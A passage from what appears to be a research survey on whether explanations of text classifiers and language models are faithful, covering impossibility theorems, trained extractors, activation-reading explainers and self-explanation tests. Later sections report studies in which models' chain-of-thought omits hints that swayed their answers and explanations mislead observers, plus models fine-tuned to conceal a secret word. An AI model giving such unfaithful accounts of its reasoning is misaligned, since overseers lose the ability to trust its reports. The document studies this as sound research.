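It is hard to say how much of the unevenness comes from the task itself, because no study here varied the task while keeping everything else fixed. The clearest reversals in these comparisons appear when the model or the way of testing changes. The measures are uneven too. Zhao and Aletras found that a measure's ability to distinguish real explanations from random ones varied more between tasks than between attribution methods. Their soft comprehensiveness measure did best on news topics, where their soft sufficiency measure did worst.

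### What the impossibility theorem proves

Experiments can't rule out a better method that nobody has tried, but two theoretical results seem to, at least for large families of methods.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means that the scores add up to the change in the model's output from a baseline. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients satisfy both conditions, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over combinations of the other features.

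Suppose a lender's model scores applicants by income alone, on a scale where the baseline is 0 and the applicant is at 1. Here are two possible models:

A(income) = income

B(income) = 3 × income up to 0.5, then 2 − income

Models A and B both output 0 at the baseline and 1 for the applicant. Because income is the only feature, completeness requires its attribution to equal that difference, so it gets a score of 1 in both models. But a small raise would increase the applicant's output under A and reduce it under B, so someone who sees only the attribution can't tell whether to advise seeking a raise. Linearity extends the example to models with many features, provided each model is a sum of separate functions of those features.

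The theorem generalises this. It assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood. It also assumes a class of models rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere, which ordinary neural networks are. Take any two behaviours near the input, such as rising and falling, and any rule for telling them apart from the attribution alone. If the rule is right about every rising model with probability at least s, and about every falling model with probability at least t, then

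s + t ≤ 1

A coin flip achieves a total of 1, so the rule has no better guarantee than guessing.

This guarantee covers the worst case, and the methods might do better on trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used each method's attributions to infer whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

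They didn't test text, and the proof doesn't fully cover it. They say the proof extends to discrete features with more than a few values, but a word that is either present or masked has only two. A similar failure does occur with words. In "Tedious and lifeless", integrated gradients gave each adjective an attribution of 0.35, although deleting either one changes nothing.

### No free lunch

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight attribution methods, including LIME, leave-one-out, gradients and integrated gradients, all fit a simple linear model to the model being explained. The methods differ in how they measure the fit and in the neighbourhood, the set of altered inputs on which the fit has to be good. Leave-one-out uses texts with one word missing, LIME uses texts with random sets of words missing, and plain gradients use tiny changes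 to the input vectors.

Let d be the worst error, over all possible inputs, of the best available simple model. Han and colleagues prove that however well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its error reaches at least d in another. This is because every simple model has an input where its error is at least d, and any neighbourhood containing that input will do. The only substantial premise is that d is above zero, meaning that the real model isn't itself simple. If the real model is simple, one explanation can be right everywhere.

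The "Tedious and lifeless" review, with its probabilities of 0.90 with either adjective and 0.20 with neither, shows the trade-off.

| Explanation | Error when one adjective is missing | Error when both are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out: 0 for each | 0 | 0.70 |
| LIME: 0.35 for each, plus a constant | 0.175 | 0.175 |

Here d is 0.175, and no linear explanation can do better than LIME's across all four versions of the text. But leave-one-out is better for someone who only wants to know what happens when one word is missing, because its answer is exact.

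Han and colleagues found the same trade-off in a network that predicts countries' life expectancy. LIME, leave-one-out and integrated gradients did best when the researchers tested explanations by setting features to zero. When they added random noise to the features instead, plain gradients and a smoothed version of them did best. Both tests used the same task, data and network.

### From the theorems to tasks

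Tasks do not appear in either theorem. The no-free-lunch result holds the model and the input fixed and varies the neighbourhood, so it applies within a single task. The impossibility result covers any sufficiently rich class of models, whatever they predict. Taken alone, it would suggest that complete and linear methods are unreliable on every task, rather than good on some and bad on others.

The conclusion that no method suits all tasks requires a further premise, that every method gives badly wrong answers on at least one task people care about. Those answers must concern the model that the task produces and a question that the task raises about changes to the model's input.

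People often do ask different questions on different tasks. A moderator may want to know which words to delete from a comment, while a loan applicant wants to know what happens if her income rises. Someone checking Nguyen's French translation may want to know why the model wrote "noir" instead of "blanc", which requires replacing words rather than deleting them. These questions involve different neighbourhoods around the input, so a linear explanation fitted to one can fail on another.

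However, neither theorem forbids a method that stays within an error tolerance on all the tasks someone has, as long as the tolerance is fixed in advance and the question is the same on every task. The question might be how the prediction changes without a given set of words. The definition of faithfulness that Madsen and colleagues use for Steerling-8B includes such a tolerance.

The part about models is an empirical claim, because training doesn't pick models at random from everything a network could compute. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that the gradient at one point reveals nothing useful about a model that could be any polynomial, but is informative if the model's gradients are known to be smooth and bounded. Nobody has shown that text classifiers are regular enough for one quick-to-compute formula to work on all of them. The evidence so far suggests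 they aren't, because Carton and colleagues found that the decisive words are often redundant in sentiment datasets and interdependent in inference datasets.

A single procedure can be equally faithful on every task if it can run the model without limit. Running the model without the rationale gives the exact effect of removing it, on any task. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend such direct querying and prove that it works for their sensitivity question, given a limit on how fast the output can change. In their example, detecting whether any of ten features matters takes about 20,000 runs for a 90% chance of success. An exhaustive search for the best rationale would also work the same way on every task, but it would be impractically slow on long texts. The theorems therefore don't rule out a general procedure, but they make it unlikely that one that needs little computation and reduces the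 model's behaviour to one number per word will be equally faithful on every task.

### Testing on each task

A practical approach is to test several attribution methods on the task and model in question. The same tests can be used across tasks. They require the finished model, a sample of texts like those it will receive, and random selections of the same length as the rationales, but no human rationales or trained extractor. The changes made to the text should match the question that users will ask. Repeating the tests with a second way of removing words shows whether the result depends on how the words are removed.

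The comparison with random selections matters most. In a test on steps of written reasoning, Basu and Chakraborty found that removing the steps marked as important produced a comprehensiveness score of 0.95 for a large Llama model on common-sense questions. But those steps beat randomly chosen ones only 19% of the time, so removing almost any steps would have produced a high score.

Agreement between attribution methods cannot replace a test of their faithfulness. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attributions for features inside a language model with the effects of changing those features. The methods agreed well with one another (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) but poorly with the measured effects. They were also much better at locating sentiment that had been added to a text than sentiment that had been removed, and on removed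 sentiment they performed close to chance.

Planting a shortcut in the training data provides a known right answer, but it requires training a copy of the model on the altered data. This test is therefore better for choosing an attribution method for an architecture than for checking the explanations of a classifier that is already trained.

A company with twenty classifiers could run the same attribution code and tests on all of them, but it would need separate results for each one. It might end up using different methods for different classifiers, and it would have to repeat the tests when the incoming texts change.

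## Extractors trained once and reused on other tasks

Running one of the slower attribution methods on all twenty classifiers would take a lot of computation, whereas an extractor needs only one run per text. If a company could train a single extractor and attach it to any finished classifier, it could explain predictions on every task with little computation. Several studies have tried reusing an explainer, but some changed the texts, others the task, and others the model.

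### Training the task model to fit its rationales

The most direct attempt comes from Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, who train a task model and an extractor together. The task model still reads the whole text when it predicts, so it doesn't lose accuracy the way a select-then-predict model does. The extractor scores every word, and a fixed rule keeps the top 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50% as the rationale. Training minimises a sum of four losses:

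total loss = label loss + α₁ × comprehensiveness loss + α₂ × sufficiency loss + α₃ × plausibility loss

The weights α₁, α₂ and α₃ set how much each goal counts. If L(text) is −log p(correct label | text), the label loss is L(full text), and the two faithfulness losses are

comprehensiveness loss = max(−m, L(full text) − L(text without the rationale)) + m

sufficiency loss = max(−m, L(rationale only) − L(full text)) + m

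averaged over the five rationale lengths. The margin m, which can differ between the two, stops training from chasing one term without limit. In the earlier review with the lovely costumes, deleting "drags" and "stale" lowered the probability of "negative" from 0.90 to 0.30, so L rose by about 1.1. With a margin of 1, the comprehensiveness loss is then zero. If the probability had fallen only to 0.85, the loss would have been 0.94. The plausibility loss compares the extractor's scores with the words that human annotators marked.

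Chan and colleagues tried two designs. In one, the task model and the extractor have separate encoders, the layers that turn words into vectors. In the other, they share an encoder and differ only in their final layers. The choice matters because the rule that keeps the top-scoring words blocks the training signal, as the sampled masks did in Lei and colleagues' model. With separate encoders, the faithfulness losses therefore adjust only the task model, which learns to depend on the words the extractor marks, and the extractor learns from the human rationales alone. With a shared encoder, all the losses shape the vectors that the extractor uses, so the faithfulness losses influence its choices indirectly.

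The separate-encoder version gets faithful rationales largely by changing the model to suit the explanation. This is legitimate when building a new classifier, and it did not reduce accuracy on film-review sentences (SST), but it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing classifier.

### The transfer test

Chan and colleagues tested whether faithfulness carries over by training a task model and extractor on SST and applying both, unchanged, to five other datasets. Each cell below gives comprehensiveness (higher is better) followed by sufficiency (lower is better), except in the last column, which gives the task model's accuracy on the sentiment datasets and its F1 on the others.

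| Dataset | UNIREX, separate encoders | The same without faithfulness losses | Integrated gradients, ordinary model | UNIREX task model's performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film reviews) | 0.319 / 0.167 | 0.142 / 0.255 | 0.119 / 0.258 | 93.8 |
| Yelp (sentiment) | 0.265 / 0.097 | 0.138 / 0.143 | 0.069 / 0.219 | 92.4 |
| Amazon (sentiment) | 0.232 / 0.098 | 0.142 / 0.158 | 0.076 / 0.224 | 89.4 |
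| Stormfront (hate speech) | 0.167 / 0.115 | 0.122 / 0.246 | 0.135 / 0.245 | 10.4 |
| OffenseEval (offensive speech) | 0.140 / 0.087 | 0.112 / 0.214 | 0.097 / 0.244 | 35.5 |
| SemEval 2018 (irony) | 0.149 / 0.102 | 0.140 / 0.252 | 0.128 / 0.248 | 32.0 |

UNIREX beats integrated gradients on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency on every task. Chan and colleagues conclude that its faithfulness is "a dataset/task agnostic property", but their results support a weaker claim. Its comprehensiveness is about half as high on the three new tasks as on SST. On hate speech, its lead over integrated gradients is 0.032, while its score has a standard deviation of 0.084 across three training runs. The gains in sufficiency are larger and steadier. With a shared encoder, sufficiency improves further, but comprehensiveness falls below that of integrated gradients on all three new tasks.

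The baseline is also weak because integrated gradients used only three steps, to keep the amount of computation comparable. On SST, fifty steps raised comprehensiveness from 0.119 to 0.265 and improved sufficiency from 0.258 to 0.199. The transfer test has no fifty-step results.

The extractor in the middle column learned from human rationales in the same way as UNIREX's, but its task model had only ordinary training. Adding the faithfulness losses more than doubled comprehensiveness on SST. When the extractor and task model have separate encoders, those losses never reach the extractor, so the improvement must come almost entirely from the task model. This kind of extractor scored far worse than fifty-step integrated gradients when attached to an ordinary classifier, even one for the task the extractor was trained on.

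To test how much the task model's training alone can affect the scores, Chan and colleagues trained a task model to fit random word scores. On SST, random words then had a comprehensiveness of 0.171, higher than three-step integrated gradients on the ordinary model. On hate speech they had 0.150, not far below UNIREX's 0.167. Their sufficiency was poor (0.327 and 0.297), but part of the comprehensiveness in the table may still reflect a model that has learned to lose confidence when words are missing. Scoring random selections on UNIREX's own task model would have shown how large that part is.

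### A sentiment model reading hate speech

Even with better baselines, a company with twenty classifiers could not use this test to answer its own question. The task model had learned only SST's positive and negative labels, and its F1 of about 10 on hate speech shows that it was not usefully detecting hate speech. It was still classifying sentiment, but in forum posts rather than film reviews.

Low accuracy doesn't by itself invalidate a test of faithfulness, and Chan and colleagues wanted to show that rationales can remain faithful when predictions are poor. Their test shows that an extractor can keep matching the same model on unfamiliar texts.

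An invented forum post reads, "Lovely street, shame about the families moving in." The sentiment model might classify it as positive because of "lovely", and the extractor, trained on film reviews, would mark that word. Both measures would score this rationale highly. But a competent hate-speech classifier would probably rely on "shame about the families", so marking "lovely" would be wrong for that classifier.

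An experiment on reuse across tasks would need a separate task model for each task:

1. Train ordinary classifiers for hate speech, offensive speech and irony on their own labels, and include versions trained on masked text so that blanks don't distort the scores.
2. Freeze these classifiers and the extractor trained on SST, and let the extractor mark words in each classifier's test texts.
3. Measure sufficiency and comprehensiveness on each classifier, for the label that classifier predicted.
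4. Compare the results with random selections of the same length, with integrated gradients at fifty steps, and with an extractor trained for that classifier.
5. Repeat the test with a second classifier for each task that relies on different words, for example because its training data contained a planted shortcut.

The last step would show a limit that training can't remove. UNIREX's separate extractor receives only the text, so it must give both classifiers the same rationale. If one classifier relies on "families" and the other on a meaningless planted token, that rationale can't be faithful to both. Such an extractor can serve several models only to the extent that they use the same words.

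### Extractors that imitate a costly method

Other researchers leave the task model alone and train an extractor to predict what a slow attribution method would say about it. Schwarzenberg, Feldhus and Möller (2021), in *Efficient Explanations from Empirical Explainers*, first ran the slow method on a large set of texts. They then copied the task model's encoder, replaced the classification layer with one that outputs a score per word, and trained the result to minimise the squared error:

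loss = average over texts x and words i of (eᵢ(x) − Eᵢ(f, x))²

Here eᵢ(x) is the extractor's score for word i, and Eᵢ(f, x) is the slow method's score for that word when it explains task model f. The paper does this for four pairs of classifier and task, covering film reviews, natural language inference, news topics and paraphrases.

The extractor needs one pass per text. Integrated gradients with 20 steps need 40 passes through the model, and Shapley value sampling needs about 2,000 for a text of 100 tokens and 20 random orders of the words. Explaining about 10,000 inference examples took 48 hours with Shapley sampling and about two minutes with the extractor, though part of that difference came from the extractor processing texts in batches.

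Schwarzenberg and colleagues argue that the extractor soon makes up for its training time, which was at most about seven hours. This figure excludes the time spent producing the training targets, each of which takes as much computation as an explanation made without the extractor. For the inference model, producing just under 100,000 targets took over 600 GPU hours. At the rate of the test run, the extractor would start to save computation only after roughly 120,000 explanations. That might suit a search engine but not a hospital with a few thousand records.

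The copies were usually close to the slow method's full results. Running the slow method with fewer samples would have come closer only with more than 5 of the 20 steps on film reviews and more than 10 of the 20 orders on inference. One error occurred on a positive review of a western, which mentions in passing that the actor Errol Flynn was "tormented" at not being taken seriously. Integrated gradients gave the word little weight, but the extractor scored it as strong evidence against the positive label. Schwarzenberg and colleagues suspect that the extractor had learned the usual effect of such words and that this outweighed the context. If so, its scores partly reflected how the classifier usually treats such words instead of how it made this particular prediction.

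In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) also wanted to avoid the instability of quick Shapley value estimates. A common estimator, KernelSHAP, fits a linear model to the outputs for random sets of kept words. With 200 such sets, two runs on the same Yelp reviews with different random seeds produced word rankings with a correlation of 0.16. A trained extractor always gives the same answer for the same text. They trained theirs on scores from 25 random orders, then measured how well each method's rankings on new texts correlated with scores computed the same way.

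| Method | Time per Yelp review | Correlation on Yelp | Correlation on MNLI (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 3.5 s | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 33 s | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Trained extractor | under 0.05 s | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| A second run with 25 random orders | 184 s | 0.84 | 0.75 |

The extractor did much better on sentiment than on inference. It had fewer training examples for inference, but the task may also be harder to imitate because a word's importance depends on the sentence it is compared with, while the same emotional words matter across many reviews. On both tasks, the extractor was as accurate as very light sampling, in which three random orders gave correlations of 0.60 and 0.47. When Yang and colleagues masked the top-ranked words to test faithfulness, the extractor beat KernelSHAP with 200 samples but lost to it with 2,000.

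Yang and colleagues also trained a classifier and its extractor on Yelp and then used both on SST sentences, where the extractor's scores had a correlation of about 0.50 with the reference scores. KernelSHAP with 100 samples reached 0.46 and took more than ninety times as long. The researchers suggest that a new domain may therefore not need a new extractor, though they advise checking an existing extractor before relying on it there. As in the UNIREX test, the task model stayed the same. The task also stayed the same, since both datasets have positive and negative labels.

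A new task model needs a new extractor. The target in the loss, Eᵢ(f, x), depends on the task model f, but the extractor's output, eᵢ(x), does not, so the extractor's output stays the same even when a new classifier changes the correct explanation. Yang and colleagues therefore collect a new training set for every model they want to explain, about 5,000 texts for Yelp. A company with twenty classifiers would have to compute twenty sets of slow explanations and train twenty extractors.

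It would help if an extractor could at least indicate when it was likely to be wrong. Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024), in *Selective Explanations*, propose two warning signs. One is disagreement among several extractors trained with different random seeds. The other is a second network that learns to predict the extractor's error. When the warning is strong, their method runs a sampling method as well and blends the two sets of scores:

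final score = λ × extractor's score + (1 − λ) × sampled score

The blending parameter λ is chosen on separate data to bring the blended scores as close as possible to a high-quality explanation. In one example, a classifier labelled a lukewarm pizza review negative. The extractor missed "not amazing" and wrongly picked out "Better than". The blended scores recovered "not amazing" and reduced the squared error from 0.31 to 0.07.

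This should catch many of the errors on unusual texts. It would probably not catch a change of classifier, because several extractors trained to imitate the old classifier could agree perfectly about a text and all be wrong about the new classifier.

### Plausible explanations travel more easily

An explanation's plausibility, or whether it convinces people, depends on the text, the label and what people count as a reason. Swapping the model changes none of these, so plausibility should, and does, carry over to new data much more easily than faithfulness.

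In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) trained T5, a text-to-text language model, to write a label followed by an explanation whenever the input began with "explain". They trained it on a mix of datasets with human explanations and datasets with only labels, then asked it for explanations on the datasets with only labels. Five raters judged each of 100 explanations per dataset, and the majority judgment was used.

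When Narang and colleagues moved their model from one inference dataset to another with more varied texts, raters accepted 82% of its explanations. They accepted 94% when it moved from one set of film reviews to IMDb. The model also marked an average of 2.2 passages per review as reasons in Amazon reviews of all kinds of products, but raters didn't score those. Moving to a different task was harder. To get explanations for common-sense questions from a model that had seen explanations only for inference, the researchers had to rewrite the questions to look like inference problems. The model then explained most of them, but the published examples are hand-picked. In one, the model answers that a music store is the place to obtain a bass fiddle and gives as its explanation that a bass fiddle is an instrument.

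The raters judged only whether the explanation supports the predicted label, so a fluent justification invented after the fact would pass. On the original inference dataset, they accepted 90% of the model's explanations but only 78% of those written by people. Narang and colleagues say that the model could generate a reasonable-sounding explanation unrelated to how it reached its answer.

A larger study of unseen tasks has the same gap, although it uses the word "faithfulness". In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) collected 34 Chinese datasets covering 11 kinds of task. They had a commercial language model write about 250,000 rationales for them, which are short written analyses rather than selections of words. They then trained Qwen models on all but one task and tested them on the one left out. The table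 gives the scores of the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Unseen task | Before training | Trained on labels only | Trained on labels and rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 72.2 | 80.8 | 81.4 |
| Stance detection | 71.5 | 87.0 | 89.4 |
| Linguistics | 37.0 | 52.4 | 53.2 |
| Reading with common sense | 67.3 | 72.6 | 73.1 |

Most of the gain came from the labels. Adding rationales helped the smallest model more, raising the half-billion-parameter model's linguistics score from 26.9 with labels alone to 41.1. On the unseen tasks, annotators rated the 7-billion-parameter model's written rationales about as highly as the commercial model's, and higher than those of a Qwen model ten times its size. They also preferred them to the rationales of a model trained only on the task in question, so varied training seems to help a model write good rationales.

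Shi and colleagues call a rationale "faithful" if it accurately reflects the input text and the final label. That is a sensible standard for a written argument, but it leaves out the model that gave the answer. The training rationales could hardly have described a Qwen model's reasons, because a different model wrote them after seeing the correct label.

There is some evidence that training a model to explain its own answers faithfully on one task can make its explanations more faithful on others. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training on explanations of tweet sentiment raised faithfulness scores by 0.072 on inference and 0.044 on news topics. These gains appeared when the model explained itself by naming important words, but training didn't reliably help on unseen tasks when the model had to black out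 those words or rewrite the text to change the label. The gains are small, and because the model was trained to explain itself, they don't show that an explainer trained for one model can be used on another.

### Explainers that read another model's internal states

An explainer could serve many models if its input included information about the model as well as the text. The obvious candidate is the model's activations, the vectors it computes at each layer. Two recent projects train language models to interpret activations.

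Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations in ordinary language. They take a vector v from the model under study, the target, and add it to the explainer's own vector h at a placeholder position, rescaled to the same length:

new h = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The explainer then reads a question such as "Is this positive sentiment?" and answers it. It was trained on about a million examples of three kinds of task: answering questions about hidden instructions given to the target, classifying text with a yes or no, and guessing the words before or after the ones that produced the activations. For a target with 8 billion parameters, training took ten hours on one high-end graphics processor.

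The tests included tasks very different from the training tasks. In one test, other researchers had fine-tuned copies of a Gemma model to hint at a secret word without stating it. The explainer named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. It matched or beat every earlier method on three of four such auditing tasks. More varied training data generally improved the results, which is encouraging for anyone who wants one explainer for many tasks.

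Its range across models is narrower. Each explainer began as a copy of its target and was tested on that target or on fine-tuned versions of it. The explainer had not been trained on the fine-tuned versions, so it does transfer between models, but only within one family. Accuracy was also modest. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on the biographies of a hundred fictional people, then gave the models only a name and asked the explainer about that person. For the open models, the explainer answered about 14% of the questions correctly, while the models themselves answered over 80% when asked directly. The explainer often guesses wrong and doesn't express uncertainty when it does.

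These tests also don't measure whether a rationale is faithful. If an explainer can find a fact in the activations, the model represents that fact, but the prediction may not have depended on it, as with attention weights.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that question. In one of its tasks, the target model gets a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint, such as "Hint: A". The explainer model predicts whether the target's answer would change without the hint, and to what. This is close to a test of comprehensiveness for one marked phrase, and the training answers come from running the target without the hint. With Qwen3-8B as the target, the explainers got the following percentages exactly right.

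| Explainer | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9 |

Li and colleagues take the gap between the two trained explainers as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings. The gap may have a simpler explanation in this task. A copy of the target can work out what the target would answer without the hint by answering the question itself, while Llama has to learn how a different model answers. Predicting the effect of deleting one hint also has limited practical value, since deleting it and rerunning the target gives the exact result with about as much compute as running the explainer. Prediction would save more compute if it covered many possible deletions at once.

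In other experiments, Li and colleagues trained several models as explainers to describe which inputs activate particular directions in Llama-3.1-8B's vectors. They then tested the explainers on whole activations, a kind of input not used in training. Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.7 out of 100, its close relative Llama-3-8B 49.3, and Qwen3-8B 21.1. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored only 12.6, because its vectors are a different size and the target's have to be translated. Its score rose to 33.8 when the translation layer was first trained to align the two models' activations. An explainer's similarity to the target model mattered more than its size. All of these explainers were trained on Llama-3.1-8B's vectors, so the scores don't show how well they would explain a model they hadn't trained on.

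Both projects suggest that reuse is most likely to work among closely related models. A company that had fine-tuned all twenty classifiers from one pretrained model would be well placed to try it, using one explainer that takes each classifier's activations as input and marks the words its prediction depends on. Neither project tested this, and the company would still have to run the comparison with random words on each classifier.

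## Language models asked to explain their own answers

A large language model can explain its own answers without a trained extractor or an attribution formula. A user can ask "Which words decided your answer?" about a film review, a loan application or a legal question, and the model will reply even if it has never seen the task before. No other explanation procedure is as general, but this one covers only the language model's own answers. A BERT classifier can't respond to the request, and a chatbot asked to explain a classifier's label can only guess, because it didn't produce the label. A company with twenty classifiers would have to use a language model for all twenty tasks before it could explain every decision this way.

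Being able to ask a model to explain any answer doesn't make its explanations faithful. The model produces an explanation as it produces all its text, by predicting what should come next. Developers train these models on people's writing and then on people's ratings of replies. Raters can tell whether a reason sounds right, but not whether it was the model's reason, so this training mostly rewards plausibility. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) give one reason for optimism in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* Because the same weights produce the answer and the explanation, a model could in principle consult or simulate its own decision process when it explains itself. They add that a model might not need self-knowledge, because if it imitates people well enough both when it classifies and when it explains, its explanations will match its behaviour anyway.

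Explanations can also shift with details that should be irrelevant. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked language models to choose the better of two summaries and explain the choice. Without changing the summaries, they varied the labels showing which one a language model had written. The labels were correct, swapped, missing or replaced by a meaningless badge. They report that verdicts and explanations moved substantially towards the labels. They also measured how much an explanation changed when swapping the labels didn't change the verdict. Such a change doesn't prove that either explanation was unfaithful, because the model's reasons may have changed too. The labels had less effect when the models had to write notes on each summary before choosing and could not edit them afterwards.

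### Marked words, reasons and reasoning

Sun distinguishes explanations that mark words in the input, explanations in free text, and chain-of-thought reasoning, which a model writes before it answers. Marked words are the easiest to test because they imply a specific change to the input. Reasons written after an answer can't have influenced it, so they are faithful only if they correctly describe how the model reached it.

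Reasoning written before the answer becomes part of the model's input, so it can influence the answer. Such reasoning can be unfaithful in two ways. First, it may have no effect on the answer. A model might write that an applicant's debts are too high and then refuse the loan, when it would have refused whatever it had written. Second, the reasoning may affect the answer but still be misleading. For example, the applicant's postcode might have led the model to write about debts instead of a steady income. The same problem arises in select-then-predict models, where a word the extractor leaves out can still affect which words it selects. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, use "causal faithfulness" to mean that the answer depends on the reasoning and "explanatory faithfulness" to mean that the explanation reflects what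 drove the decision.

### Removing the words the model names

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy test marked words as follows:

1. Ask the model for the sentiment of a review, and allow "unknown" as an answer.
2. Ask it to list the most important words, such that the sentiment would be impossible to determine without them.
3. Replace those words in the review with a marker for redacted text.
4. Ask for the sentiment again in a new conversation, where the model can't see its earlier replies. The explanation passes if the model can no longer classify the review.

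Suppose a model classifies "The plot drags and the jokes are stale" as negative and names "drags" and "stale" as the words that led to its answer. With both words redacted, it should answer "unknown". If it had named "plot" and "jokes" instead, it would probably still answer "negative" with those redacted, and the explanation would fail the test.

In a variant, researchers ask the model to edit the text so that its own answer changes. Llama 2 70B rejected a CV for a senior software job. When asked for a minimal edit that would reverse the decision, it changed the candidate's degree from biology to computer science. In a new conversation, it accepted the edited CV.

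Madsen and colleagues ran these tests on Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models. The results depended on the model, the task and the kind of explanation. The largest Llama 2 named words faithfully on an inference task and simple artificial stories, but not on film reviews. Its edits were faithful only on film reviews. On film reviews, Mistral did best when it listed words, and the larger Falcon did best when it redacted them itself. Rewording the request made little difference to Llama 2's results, so careful prompting would probably not have fixed them.

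The test has weaknesses common to deletion methods, which earlier sections described. A model could pass by redacting the whole review, although Madsen and colleagues did not see this happen. They also discarded every text that a model misclassified, so the test does not cover a model's explanations of its errors.

*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* tested two versions of Tulu-2, a fine-tuned Llama 2, which classified tweets as positive or negative and named the single most important word. Redacting that word changed the label for 12.4% of tweets with the smaller model and 13.4% with the larger one. Redacting the word ranked highest by leave-one-out, which reruns the model once per word with that word removed, changed the label more than twice as often, for 34.2% and 30.4% of tweets. With only two labels, hardly any other choice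 of word could have done better than leave-one-out's.

Those models date from 2023, and newer ones may do better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models more often succeed in editing a text so that their own label for it changes, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems, because a model that knows what a positive review looks like can write an edit that would change almost any competent classifier's label, including its own.

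### Inserting a hint

For reasoning written before the answer, the most common test plants an influence and checks whether the model reports it:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that favours another answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B".
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check, usually with another language model, whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

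In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied this test to reasoning models, which are trained to think at length before answering. According to Tapwal and colleagues, the models seldom revealed the hints even when these had clearly influenced their answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a more favourable study, which found QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 substantially more faithful than models without such training. That study used one kind of hint and one set of exam questions.

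Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. One set of six hints changed its answers to 35% of exam questions. When a hint influenced an answer to an inference question, an observer who read the model's reasoning detected that influence only 12% of the time.

An example from Hase and Potts shows how hard it can be to score a reply. A woman asks whether it was morally unacceptable to eat the last donut, which her husband had said he was saving for the morning. Without a hint, gpt-oss-120b answers yes. When the prompt ends with "I think the answer is no, but what do you think?", it answers no. Its reasoning notes the user's opinion, then argues that taking the donut was a minor matter, as if the opinion had made no difference. But Hase and Potts describe this reasoning as not mentioning the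 opinion. The reply would pass with a judge who looks only for a mention of the opinion, but not with one who looks for an admission that it influenced the answer. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, left hint tests out of their comparison because the results are sensitive to how researchers identify an acknowledgement.

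The basic test also counts only cases in which the hint had an effect, so a model that always wrote "I relied on the professor's opinion" would get a perfect score. Cheah and colleagues therefore count it as an error either to leave out a real influence or to report one that wasn't there.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Every explanation leaves something out, but in these cases the hint reversed the answer, which makes it a critical cause. Under the definition that Barez, Wu and colleagues use, an explanation that omits a critical cause is unfaithful.

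### Predicting the answer to an altered question

Mayne and colleagues use a prediction test that needs no hint. An observer, which is another language model, predicts the model's answer to an altered question with and without seeing the model's explanation of its original answer. The score is how much the explanation improves the observer's predictions, as a share of the largest possible improvement. In one task, the model says whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. The altered question describes another patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two features, such as age. If the model changes its answer because the new patient is older, an explanation that mentioned age should help the observer predict the change.

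Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, including some leading models at the start of 2026. They used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and dilemmas about whom a car should hit. Every model's explanations improved the five observers' accuracy, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, or 11.0% to 36.5% of the possible improvement. Results were similar when the observers read the models' reasoning instead of the explanations written for users.

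Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. An observer who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would achieve 77.8% of the possible improvement, compared with the 35.6% achieved using that model's explanations.

Explanations sometimes misled observers. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five observers to the wrong prediction. This table gives the share of highly misleading explanations for ten of the models.

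| Model | Highly misleading explanations (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 15.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 12.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.8 |
| GPT-5 nano | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.8 |

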